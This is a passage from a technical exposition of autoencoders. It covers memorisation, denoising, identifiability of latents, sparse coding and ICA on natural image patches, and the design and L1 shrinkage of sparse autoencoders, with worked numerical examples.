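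Even a large training set can leave some directions in input space uncovered. For example, the border pixels of handwritten digit images are almost always blank. In *Identity Crisis*, fully connected networks with one and ten layers, trained on 60,000 digits, reproduced new digits and blends of two digits but failed on other patterns. A convolutional network with 20 layers came reasonably close to reproducing those patterns too.

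A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position, so each patch of an image is a training example for that filter. A 28 × 28 image gives a 5 × 5 filter 784 examples from which to learn its 25 weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single convolutional layer learns the identity exactly from one image if enough of the image's patches are linearly independent. Consistent with this, larger filters and smaller training images both made their networks copy inputs less and tend more towards outputting the training image for every input.

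Depth also affects what an autoencoder learns. When trained on a single image of a digit, shallow fully connected networks produced noise on unfamiliar inputs, while deeper ones output the digit whatever the input. Deep linear networks did the same. They can compute only what a single matrix can, so depth must have changed which solution gradient descent found.

The number of parameters was a poor predictor of whether a network would copy its input or produce a constant. A convolutional network with 1,024 channels and about 25 million weights in each middle layer still copied its input after training on one image. Adding channels didn't stop a 20-layer network from producing a constant, but training it on 60,000 examples did.

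### Training examples as attractors

If a network reproduces an example exactly, that example is a fixed point of the map from input to output. It is also an attractor if nearby inputs converge to it when we repeatedly feed the output back in. In one dimension, if the output changes by 0.8 when the input changes by 1 near the example, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.8, then to 0.64, and to 0.11 after ten passes. This slope is 1 everywhere for a network that copies every input, so errors don't shrink, and 0 for a constant function. In more dimensions, the example is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's derivatives, is below 1 in absolute value at that example.

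Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a ten-layer network on 500 photographs until the loss was below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs satisfied the eigenvalue condition. Iterating the network recovered many of them even when noise replaced half the image. Iterating from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise revealed no attractors other than the training examples. In smaller tests with several activation functions and optimisers, attractors appeared wherever training reached a low enough loss.

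*How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* defines memorisation as requiring some way to recover the training examples from the network, so it is not the same as exact fitting. The paper notes that exact fitting usually takes more latents than there are training examples.

Low error on new inputs doesn't rule out memorisation either. A memorising network can appear to copy its input in one pass, and produce a stored example only after its output is fed back in many times. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2018 that for any n training examples in m dimensions, some two-layer ReLU network with (n + 1)m hidden units has every example as an attractor and an expected error on new data as small as we like. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a network. In their experiments, training examples were more likely to be recovered when the network was wider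 or deeper. A 14-layer network trained on 20 images of digits mapped arbitrary images to one of those 20 in a single pass.

Narrow codes may produce similar behaviour for a different reason. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with between 2 and 512 latents. Those with 16 latents or fewer had higher test error, and their attractors resembled training images more closely. They attribute this to too strong a constraint on the network, not to spare capacity. However, they measured resemblance by cosine similarity to the nearest training image, and a blurred average of many digits can also score highly. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of storage than recovering the original image almost exactly.

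### Adding noise to the input

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and learns to reconstruct the clean one. Copying the input is no longer optimal, because the copy would include the corruption.

Suppose the corruption is Gaussian noise n with variance s² in every direction, independent of the input, and let W = DE. The error is (x − Wx) − Wn. The noise has mean zero, so the cross terms average out, leaving

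    denoising loss = reconstruction loss + s²‖W‖².

For a component with variance v of which the network returns a share w, this is

    v(1 − w)² + s²w².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = v/(v + s²). With s² = 1, the network multiplies the components with variances 9, 4 and 1 by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. These components also contribute 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the denoising loss, for a total of 2.2. A network that copied its noisy input would have a loss of 3, with 1 from each direction, and a network that always output the mean would have a loss of 14.

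Noise therefore favours directions with large variance even when the number of latents is not limited. Unlike an L2 penalty on the weights, noise never removes a direction completely, because v/(v + s²) is above zero whenever v is. If the network has only two latents, the best choice is still u₁ and u₂, which gives a denoising loss of 0.9 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.7.

### Predicting each feature from the others

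Another common kind of corruption is dropout, which sets each input feature to zero with probability p, so the network has to predict the missing features from the others. Steck (2020), in *Autoencoders that don't overfit towards the Identity*, showed that dropout only partly stops a linear autoencoder from predicting a feature from itself. On average, it just adds an L2 penalty on the product DE, which weights each feature's entries by p/(1 − p) times that feature's mean square.

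Take the two quantities from the introduction, with variance 5 each and covariance 3, and let p = ½. The penalty weight is 5 for both, and the best map reconstructs the first quantity as

    0.45 × itself + 0.16 × the other.

The network still predicts each feature mainly from that feature's own value in the input, which Steck calls overfitting towards the identity. This matters for tasks such as recommendation, where the useful information about an item is how it relates to other items.

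His remedy counts errors only on the features that dropout removed. For a network without a narrow hidden layer, he proved that this drives the self-prediction to zero and gave the solution in closed form. In the example, the first quantity becomes 0.3 times the other. Limiting the number of latents doesn't solve the problem on its own. In one of his experiments, with 17,769 features, ordinary denoising networks began to lose accuracy once they had about 100 latents.

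### The reconstruction as a gradient

For small Gaussian noise, we can say what a denoising autoencoder learns even if it is nonlinear. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that, given enough capacity and examples,

    (reconstruction − input) / s²

approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density, also called the score. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, so the network moves an unlikely input towards more likely ones. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the idea to earlier work by Vincent.

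We can check this for Gaussian data with the linear example. With s² = 1, the network reconstructs (6, 2, 1) as (5.4, 1.6, 0.5), a change of (−0.6, −0.4, −0.5). The gradient of the log density is −x/v along each component, or (−0.67, −0.5, −1), which differs from the change because the noise is large. With s² = 0.01, the change divided by s² is (−0.67, −0.50, −0.99), which nearly equals the gradient. *Representation Learning* (2012) adds that the derivative of the reconstruction function estimates second derivatives of the density.

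We can also penalise the network directly for being sensitive to its input, instead of adding noise. Rifai and colleagues' contractive autoencoder of 2011 penalises the squared derivatives of the code. In a linear network, that penalty is proportional to ‖E‖², so dividing E by 10 and multiplying D by 10 cuts the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing any reconstruction. Tied weights prevent this rescaling. Alain and Bengio penalised the derivatives of the whole reconstruction function instead. In a linear network, these derivatives form the matrix DE, so a penalty of strength s² equals the noise term derived above. In a nonlinear network, this penalty and added noise are approximately equivalent when the noise is small.

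### Denoising with few examples

An autoencoder that is prevented from copying its input can still memorise its training examples. For a finite training set, the function with the lowest denoising loss returns a weighted average of the training examples, with the most weight on those nearest the noisy input. If the only examples are 2 and −2 and the noise has variance 1, this function returns 1.52 for an input of 0.5. The best linear denoiser would return 0.4.

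The question matters for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step with a denoising autoencoder. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a small version with one layer of ReLU latents. They proved that if there are at least as many latents as training examples, and the dot products between examples are negative, the loss has a local minimum where each example has its own latent, whose weights are a scaled copy of that example. If the examples instead form well-separated clusters with many members each, the loss has a local minimum where each cluster has a block of latents. Each block captures the leading directions of its cluster and shrinks them by the v/(v + s²) rule, with v measured around zero instead of the mean.

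These theorems don't determine which minimum training will reach, but trained networks matched the theorems' predictions. Networks trained on five photographs of faces had weights that were recognisably those photographs, while the weights of networks trained on 10,000 reflected statistics of the whole set. A third theorem covers mixed datasets, where a network can memorise duplicated images and still generalise on the rest. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), as the training set grows, diffusion models pass through an intermediate stage in which they have attractors that aren't training examples.

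In this kind of memorising network, usually only one latent is active on a training image. Zhang, Li and colleagues used such uneven activity to detect memorised images in three larger diffusion models. Given one memorised and one new image, their score ranked the memorised one higher at least 98.7% of the time. A latent that fires on a single image is awkward for interpretability because it is sparse and easy to describe but corresponds to no general feature of the data. The generalising network's blocks don't determine a unique set of axes either, because their formula leaves the rotation within each block arbitrary, at least among rotations that keep the latents positive on that block's cluster.

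### Noise doesn't choose the axes

Every linear denoising autoencoder has the same freedom. The denoising loss depends on the encoder and decoder only through their product DE, so mixing the latents with any invertible matrix leaves the loss unchanged. Steck points out that the dropout penalty is also the same for every factorisation of DE, and his modified loss has this property too.

Denoising stops the network as a whole from copying its input, but the encoder can still copy it. With three latents in the example, we could set E = I and let D do all the shrinking. The code would then be an exact copy of the noisy input, and the denoising loss would still be 2.2, the lowest possible. We could get the same loss by letting the encoder do the shrinking, or by mixing the latents in any reversible way.

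With noise, the eigenvectors of the composed map DE are the principal components u₁, u₂ and u₃. Their eigenvalues, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, are distinct, so an eigenvalue decomposition of DE recovers them. Without noise, DE would be the identity and every direction would be an eigenvector. Even with noise, no individual latent has to match any of the three components.

Alain and Bengio's result doesn't help to interpret the code either. Their theorems concern only the function from input to output, which is why they hold for any parametrisation of the autoencoder. *Deep Learning of Representations* makes the related point that this probabilistic interpretation doesn't define any latent variables.

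### Warping the code of a deep network

A deep autoencoder can transform its code with any invertible function that the encoder can compute and the decoder can undo. Neither input noise nor a penalty on the whole reconstruction function limits which transformations it can use.

Suppose two latents are independent standard Gaussians. Rotate each code around the origin by 90 degrees times its distance from the origin. Codes at different distances turn by different amounts, so the result is a swirl:

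| Original code | Rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 45° | (0.35, 0.35) |
| (1, 0) | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 180° | (−2, 0) |

The original first latent rises steadily down the table, while the new first latent falls and the new second latent rises and then falls. Yet the new latents are also independent standard Gaussians, because a standard Gaussian is spread evenly around each circle centered on the origin, and rotating the points on a circle keeps them evenly spread. The distribution of the codes therefore would not reveal which pair was the original.

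Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that this problem is general, because any continuous data can be turned into independent latents in infinitely many ways. For the weather readings from the introduction, their construction can make the first latent the day's temperature as a percentile of all days, and the second its humidity as a percentile of days with the same temperature. These latents are independent however strongly temperature and humidity depend on each other. Starting with humidity, or with any smooth mixture of the two, gives a different independent pair. Independence alone therefore can't identify the causes of the data when the decoder is an unrestricted nonlinear function.

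The introduction mentioned a similar theorem from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. To prove it, Locatello and colleagues convert each independent factor to a standard Gaussian, rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes every factor, and convert back.

A theorem about what the data determine doesn't prove that a particular method will fail, because the method's extra constraints might happen to favour the right axes. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets with known factors such as position, size and colour, using various penalties intended to separate the factors. The random seed and the strength of the penalty generally mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.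 The noise in a variational autoencoder restricts the axes, as in the linear case, but these results show that it doesn't reliably align them with the factors.

### Adding information or restricting the decoder

Side information can rule out alternatives such as the swirl. Suppose we know the season of each weather reading, and one factor varies more in winter while the other varies more in summer. Within each season the Gaussian cloud is stretched, so the swirl no longer gives independent latents. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2020) applies this idea to an observed variable such as a time or a class label. It proves that the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each, under suitable conditions that include enough variation in how the observed variable affects the factors.

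*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) showed that a model can learn to separate the factors that vary across images by training on pairs in which only some of those factors differ. In this setting, the learner needs to know how many factors changed but not which ones.

Other replies restrict the decoder. In *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) assumed that the decoder preserves small distances and that the factors aren't Gaussian. The first assumption excludes the swirl, which stretches some small distances. The second is also necessary because rotations preserve all distances. Independent Gaussians with equal variances stay independent when rotated, but non-Gaussian factors generally become dependent.

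*Identifiability of Deep Generative Models Without Auxiliary Information* (Kivva et al., 2022) considers a weaker restriction, with piecewise linear decoders, such as ReLU networks, and codes distributed as a mixture of Gaussians. If the decoder never maps two codes to the same output, the latents are identifiable up to a shift and an invertible matrix. These assumptions rule out nonlinear warps but still allow the same arbitrary mixing as in the linear autoencoder.

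## Natural image patches: principal components against sparse and independent components

An objective that depends only on the covariance of the data can't distinguish two causes from their sum and difference. Photographs are the best-known case where a further assumption visibly changes the result. PCA on small patches of photographs gives waves that cover the whole patch. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead assumed that each patch contains only a few active features. Their method found short edges at particular places, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

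### Two rarely active sources

A two-dimensional example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose two independent sources s₁ and s₂ generate the data along the directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8):

    x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂.

Each source has mean 0 and variance 1, and each is zero on most inputs. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors point along a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The PCA latents are therefore proportional to s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, so each source activates both.

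Both sets of axes reconstruct every input exactly, but their codes have different L1 costs if all decoder directions have length 1:

| Input | Code in the true directions | L1 | Code on the PCA axes | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.34 |
| a₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 1.34 |
| a₁ + a₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.79, 0) | 1.79 |
| a₁ − a₂ | (1, −1) | 2 | (0, 0.89) | 0.89 |

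The true directions give a lower penalty than the PCA axes when one source is active, but a higher one when both are. If each source is active with probability p and takes two opposite values equally often, the true directions have the lower average penalty when p is below about 0.51. At p = 0.1, the average is 0.63 for the true directions and 0.81 for the PCA axes.

No other dictionary gives a lower L1 penalty than the true directions on inputs with one active source. We can think of a code as a path from the origin to the input, with each step along one decoder direction. The L1 penalty is the length of that path. The shortest path is a straight line, which is possible only if the dictionary contains a direction along the input.

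With Gaussian sources, minimizing the same penalty gives the wrong directions. The covariance matrix is unchanged, but the average L1 penalty is now 1.60 in the true directions and 1.51 on the PCA axes. This minimum isn't unique, because two directions about 71 degrees apart, placed symmetrically around the first principal component, also give 1.51. So a sparsity penalty can recover the sources only if they are sparse.

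### Why PCA gives waves

If we cut patches from random places in many photographs, every pixel is equally likely to land on any part of a scene. The covariance of two pixels then depends on the distance and direction between them, but hardly at all on where they sit in the patch.

Waves are the eigenvectors of a covariance like this. Take a long row of pixels, and let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels d places apart. Multiplying the wave cos(ωj) by the covariance matrix gives, at pixel i,

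    Σ_d c(d) cos(ω(i + d)) = [Σ_d c(d) cos(ωd)] × cos(ωi).

The sine terms cancel because c(d) = c(−d), so the output is the same wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, which is the wave's eigenvalue. If c is 1 for a pixel with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 beyond that, the eigenvalue is 1 + cos ω. This is 2 for a constant pattern, 1 for a wave that repeats every four pixels and 0 for one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Slow waves have the largest variance here, as they do in photographs.

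Shifting a wave sideways doesn't change its eigenvalue, so the covariance doesn't determine where its crests fall. In a real patch, the borders make the eigenvalues of shifted waves unequal and distort the waves slightly.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) shows all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 image patches. The components spread over the whole patch, and most look nothing like the response pattern of any known cell in the visual cortex. The first few appear oriented, but only because they consist of a small number of low-frequency waves.

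A control experiment supports this explanation. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). Randomising the phases while keeping the strengths turns a photograph into cloud-like noise with the same covariance. The principal components of the noise images looked identical to those of the photographs, so the oriented edges in the photographs can't have produced the components.

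Edges depend on phase because a sharp step appears only where the crests of many waves line up. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), also demonstrated that pairs of pixels don't carry enough information to describe a line. Olshausen and Field took a picture of squiggly lines and generated two new images, flipping pixels until certain statistics matched the original. One image matched the joint distribution of every pair of pixels within a radius of eight pixels but contained no lines. The other matched the joint distribution of 3 × 3 blocks, and its lines resembled the originals. Two pixels of the same shade could belong to a line in almost any direction, but a third pixel can show whether the line continues.

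### The sparse coding objective

Sparse coding uses the same linear decoder as the autoencoders so far. In the notation of the earlier sections, and with the mean of the data at zero, the objective for one patch x is

    ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the code, where σ sets the scale and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) as the function S(u), with similar results. For codes of the same Euclidean length, all three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated than when it is spread over several latents. For example, log(1 + u²) gives a penalty of 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71).

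The objective also has a probabilistic interpretation. The reconstruction term corresponds to Gaussian noise in the error, and the penalty corresponds to a prior distribution over the latents. A penalty of |u| gives a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With a Gaussian prior, S would be u², which, like an equal L2 penalty on the weights, doesn't favor one rotation of the latents over another.

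There is no encoder. The method finds each code by a separate minimisation, and training alternates between the code and the dictionary:

1. Keep D fixed and adjust z to minimise the objective for each patch.
2. Keep the codes fixed and change D in proportion to the average of (x − Dz)zᵀ. This moves each decoder direction towards whatever the reconstruction missed while that latent was active.
3. Rescale each decoder direction so that all latents keep the same variance.

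Without the third step, the method could halve every latent and double every decoder direction. That would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

During the first step, the latents compete. Ignoring a constant factor in the speed, zᵢ changes at the rate

    (Dᵀx)ᵢ − (DᵀDz)ᵢ − (penalty slope)/2.

The first term measures how well the patch matches the latent's decoder direction. The second subtracts the part that the current reconstruction already accounts for. In the two-source example, suppose D contains the true directions, the penalty is 0.2 times the L1 norm and the input is a₁. The matches are 1 and 0.6, so an encoder that computed only Dᵀx would activate both latents. In sparse coding, the first latent settles at 0.9, which accounts for 0.54 of the second latent's 0.6 match. The remaining 0.06 is below 0.1, which is half the penalty slope, so the second latent stays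 at exactly zero. Sparse autoencoders replace this minimisation with a single pass through a learned encoder.

### Tests on known ingredients

Olshausen and Field tested the method on artificial images with known components before applying it to photographs. The first set contained single pixels, each active rarely and independently. The second contained rarely active waves covering the whole patch. The third contained non-orthogonal Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out around a centre. Starting from random decoder directions, the method recovered the components in all three sets.

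The test with waves matters most for interpreting the results on photographs. The method returned patterns covering the whole patch when the images consisted of such patterns, so neither the objective nor the algorithm forces decoder directions to cover only a small part of the patch. When the directions learned from photographs do so, it is because of the photographs themselves.

### Edges, and the comparison with visual cortex

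For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs to make low and high spatial frequencies about equally strong, because the squared error would otherwise depend mostly on the low frequencies. The filter also removed the finest detail. They then trained 192 latents on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

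Most of the resulting decoder directions were short, oriented edges or bars. Together they covered the positions, orientations and scales in the patch. The few others were slowly varying patterns that spread more widely.

Olshausen and Field compared these patterns with simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. A simple cell responds to light and dark in one small region of the visual field, and prefers one orientation and a limited range of scales. The measurements match only roughly. The learned patterns had an average bandwidth, or range of scales, of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for the cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the cells.

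Experimenters measure what makes a cell respond, so a decoder direction isn't quite the right thing to compare with a cell. Olshausen and Field therefore also showed the model a single spot at each position and recorded each latent's value. The response patterns closely resembled the decoder directions but were somewhat smaller, because competition between the latents makes each one more selective.

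Training also made the codes sparser, as measured by kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3, and it is 0 for a Gaussian and large for a sparse quantity. The codes had a kurtosis of 20 with the learned dictionary and 7 with a random dictionary and the same penalty. The learned dictionary's reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The penalty pushes latents towards zero with any dictionary, so sparse codes alone are weak evidence that the dictionary fits the data.

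The resemblance to simple cells is better evidence, because nothing in the objective refers to the brain. But the experimenters knew the right answer for the artificial images, and they had no such answer for photographs, which result from objects and lighting rather than from adding edges together. Short edges describe photographs efficiently, and the visual cortex appears to use a similar description. Olshausen and Field also noted that their model didn't explain other properties of simple cells, such as a preference for one direction of motion, or the more complex responses of cells at later stages of vision. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) later examined what sparse coding would imply for neurobiology, in particular when the code has more latents than the input has dimensions.

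### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) reaches a similar result from a different assumption, that the data are a linear mixture x = As of statistically independent sources. It estimates the mixing matrix A from x alone. In the usual example, two people speak in a room, and two microphones each record a different weighted sum of their voices.

Independence is enough to identify the sources of a linear mixture, provided they aren't Gaussian. It wasn't enough in the previous section, where the data had passed through an unrestricted nonlinear function. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) divides the problem into two parts.

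The first part is whitening, which rescales the data along their principal components so that every direction has variance 1. In the two-source example, this means dividing the PCA latents by √1.6 and √0.4, which gives

    (s₁ + s₂)/√2   and   (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These are the sources rotated by 45 degrees, with one sign flipped. The directions a₁ and a₂ were about 53 degrees apart, but whitening has made them perpendicular. This always happens, because a linear map from uncorrelated sources of variance 1 to uncorrelated outputs of variance 1 must be a rotation or a reflection. For 256 pixels, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 65,536 to 32,640, the number of independent angles in a rotation. Whitening uses all the information in the covariance, since the whitened data have the same covariance after any rotation.

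The second part is to find the rotation. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. ICA therefore looks for the directions in which the whitened data are least Gaussian. If both sources have kurtosis κ, a direction at angle θ from the first source has kurtosis

    κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

Sources that are active 10% of the time, and take one of two opposite values when active, have κ = 7. The kurtosis is 7 along a source direction and 3.5 at 45 degrees, where PCA left the axes. For Gaussian sources κ is 0, so the kurtosis is 0 at every angle. The whitened cloud is then perfectly round, so its shape can't be used to find the source directions.

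Kurtosis can also fail for non-Gaussian sources. If the sources in the example are active exactly a third of the time, κ is again 0. Hyvärinen and Oja consider such cases very rare, and other measures of non-Gaussianity can still find the rotation.

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, described ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to second order and therefore gives orthogonal directions. He also proved that when there are no more sources than observations, the mixing is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian, as Wang and Seigal (2026) state the result in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

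The proof that independent component analysis still works with one Gaussian source uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved independently in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. If a rotation of the sources gives independent latents but does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, then at least one source appears in two latents. The weights of those two latents are perpendicular, so at least one other source must also appear in both, or their dot product would not be zero. By the theorem, both shared sources are Gaussian. No such rotation therefore exists when at most one source is Gaussian.

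ICA leaves the order, sign and scale of the sources undetermined, but these ambiguities are harmless. When there are more sources than observations, the old condition no longer guarantees uniqueness, and Wang and Seigal give the condition that does. The discussion of experiments on synthetic data covers the related question of uniqueness for sparse dictionaries.

Sparse coding assumes that the sources are sparse, whereas ICA also works for other non-Gaussian sources, such as those spread evenly over an interval. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that methods assuming a particular kind of distribution can give completely wrong results when the assumption is false. The two-source example shows this for the L1 penalty, which is lower for the PCA axes than for the source axes once the sources are active more than about half the time.

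Real data may not be a linear mixture of independent sources. In a photograph, one object can hide another, so their contributions don't simply add. ICA then still finds the least Gaussian directions in the data. These can be useful, for example when they separate two clusters that the first principal component merges, but no theorem guarantees that they correspond to the causes of the data.

### Reconstruction in place of an orthogonality constraint

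After whitening, ICA has to keep its latents from all converging on the same source. The standard method does this by requiring the rows of the encoder to be perpendicular unit vectors. This constraint can't be met with more latents than input dimensions, because a space can't contain more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

In 2011, Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced this requirement with the reconstruction loss of a linear autoencoder with tied weights. Their objective, reconstruction ICA, averages the following over the data:

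    λ‖x − EᵀEx‖² + Σᵢ g((Ex)ᵢ).

The function g is a smooth version of the L1 penalty. Here λ multiplies the reconstruction term, so a larger λ puts more weight on reconstruction.

For whitened data, the reconstruction loss turns out to be the orthogonality requirement in another form. The error on an input is (I − EᵀE)x. When the covariance is the identity, the average squared length of any matrix times x is the sum of that matrix's squared entries, so the reconstruction loss is

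    ‖EᵀE − I‖².

Le and colleagues proved that this equals ‖EEᵀ − I‖² plus a constant. The first term is zero exactly when the rows of E are perpendicular unit vectors, so if there are no more latents than dimensions, the objective becomes ordinary ICA as λ grows.

The reconstruction loss therefore prevents the latents from vanishing or duplicating each other. As in any linear autoencoder with tied weights, it does not determine the rotation, so the penalty g has to determine it.

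The objective still makes sense when the code is overcomplete. In two dimensions, three encoder rows 120 degrees apart, each with squared length 2/3, reconstruct every input perfectly, but so do two perpendicular unit rows and a third row of zeros. Le and colleagues observed that some rows can shrink to zero, and they prevented this with a further constraint on the rows' lengths. So the reconstruction loss can't by itself ensure that an overcomplete network uses all its latents.

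The new objective also depended less on exact whitening. Le and colleagues trained both methods on 20,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. On both raw and approximately whitened patches, ordinary ICA learned noisy patterns, while reconstruction ICA learned more structured ones. With six times as many latents as input dimensions, reconstruction ICA took about an hour, compared with two days for an earlier overcomplete ICA method.

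The paper also helps to explain why sparse coding, ICA and sparse autoencoders all learned edges from photographs. A sparse autoencoder with tied weights, linear activations, no biases and an L1-type penalty has the same objective as reconstruction ICA. So does sparse coding if its codes must equal Ex instead of coming from a separate minimisation. Most sparse autoencoders in current use do not meet these conditions, because they have a nonlinear encoder with biases.

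### The directions that matter for recognition

Olshausen and Field's filter compensated for a bias in the squared error, which gives equally large errors the same weight whether they occur in a slow wave or an edge. Slow waves hold most of the variance, so a network that minimises reconstruction loss on unfiltered photographs fits them first. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how useful these high-variance directions are for recognising what a photograph shows.

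They computed the principal components of several image datasets and projected every image, in both the training and test sets, onto either the components with the largest variance or those with the smallest. They then trained a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, to classify the projected images. On TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it reached a test accuracy of 45% with the top components, which explained 90% of the pixel variance. With the bottom components, which explained only 20%, it reached 55%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets of components overlap.)

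The two sets of components being compared differ in both how much variance they explain and how many components they contain. Because the variances of photographs fall off quickly, a few components explain the top 90% of the variance, while the bottom 20% is spread over many. The comparison shows that variance is a poor guide to usefulness for recognition, but not that a typical bottom component is more useful than a typical top one. "Uninformative" is also too strong, since random guessing among 200 classes would be right only 0.5% of the time.

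The advantage of the bottom components grew when images had backgrounds, higher resolution or more finely divided classes. On images without backgrounds, reconstruction and recognition relied on much the same directions, and a linear code with a fifth as many latents as input dimensions served both well. On TinyImagenet, the code's usefulness for recognition increased only in proportion to the number of latents.

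Balestriero and LeCun observed that deep nonlinear autoencoders, like linear ones, learn high-variance components first. This makes the problem worse, because the reconstructions can look good long before the network has learned the detail that matters most for recognition.

They also found that reconstruction loss doesn't determine how useful the learned code is. They trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other also had a linear classifier attached to its code during training. Among networks with the same reconstruction loss on both training and test images, classification accuracy from the code ranged from about 50% to almost 90%.

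A likely explanation for this difference is that the networks kept different low-variance details, which matter for recognition but barely affect the loss. Arbitrary mixing of the latents can't explain it, because a linear classifier can undo any invertible linear mixing. The gap also remained with a nonlinear classifier. High accuracy would not show that single latents are interpretable, because the classifier uses the whole code.

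Denoising can make an autoencoder's code more useful for recognition, but only with some kinds of noise. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding equal Gaussian noise to every pixel doesn't change how well a classifier can recognize images from a linear autoencoder's code. Such noise only shrinks the components that the network keeps, and a classifier can undo the shrinkage. Masking, which hides patches of the image for the network to predict from the rest, can change which directions the network keeps. In their linear analysis, masking helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On images of Arabic digits, where the features that were good for reconstruction were already good for recognition, hiding blocks of pixels made the code worse. The best block size varied between datasets.

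## What each part of a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder computes its latents in a single pass through a learned encoder, which is much faster than the minimisation in sparse coding. However, one matrix multiplication and one activation function must determine both which latents are active and how large they are.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design, which follows a 2023 SAE by Bricken and colleagues:

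    z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)
    reconstruction = Dz + c
    loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the L1 norm of the code, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and every column of D has length 1. Subtracting c before encoding doesn't let the encoder compute anything new, because subtracting Ec from b would have the same effect.

The examples use the two directions from the section on image patches, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. Each feature is now either absent or present with strength 1, c is zero, and the decoder directions of the two latents are a₁ and a₂.

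### The L1 penalty limits copying but shrinks the code

Without the L1 penalty, a wide SAE can copy its input using any set of axes, for example with a pair of ReLU latents for each coordinate. The code for a₂ then has an L1 norm of 1.4, compared with 1 if the dictionary contains a₂ itself, so the penalty favours the dictionary that contains a₂.

L0 would be the natural thing to penalise, but it changes only in whole steps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. L1 has a slope, but it also penalises the size of each active latent. Suppose one latent with a unit decoder direction represents an input of strength x. The loss is

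    (x − z)² + λz,

which is lowest at z = x − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best value is 0.8. The exact code has a loss of 0.4, and the shrunken one has a loss of 0.36. This underestimate is called shrinkage. The L2 penalty on the weights of a linear autoencoder multiplied each component by a share, whereas L1 subtracts a fixed amount, so weak activations lose proportionally more. An input of strength 0.3 gets a latent value of only 0.1.

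The amount of shrinkage also depends on which other latents are active. With λ = 0.4, the best code for a₁ + a₂ is (0.875, 0.875), because the two directions overlap and each latent makes up for part of what the other loses. If their dot product were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the best code would be (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying every latent by one correction factor therefore can't undo the shrinkage.

### The length of the decoder directions

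The L1 penalty works only if, as in sparse coding, something stops the latents from shrinking while their decoder directions grow. In the one-latent example, a decoder direction of length 10 lets the network reconstruct 0.98 with a latent value of 0.098, so the penalty falls from 0.32 to about 0.04. This removes most of the shrinkage in the reconstruction, but also most of the pressure towards sparse codes.

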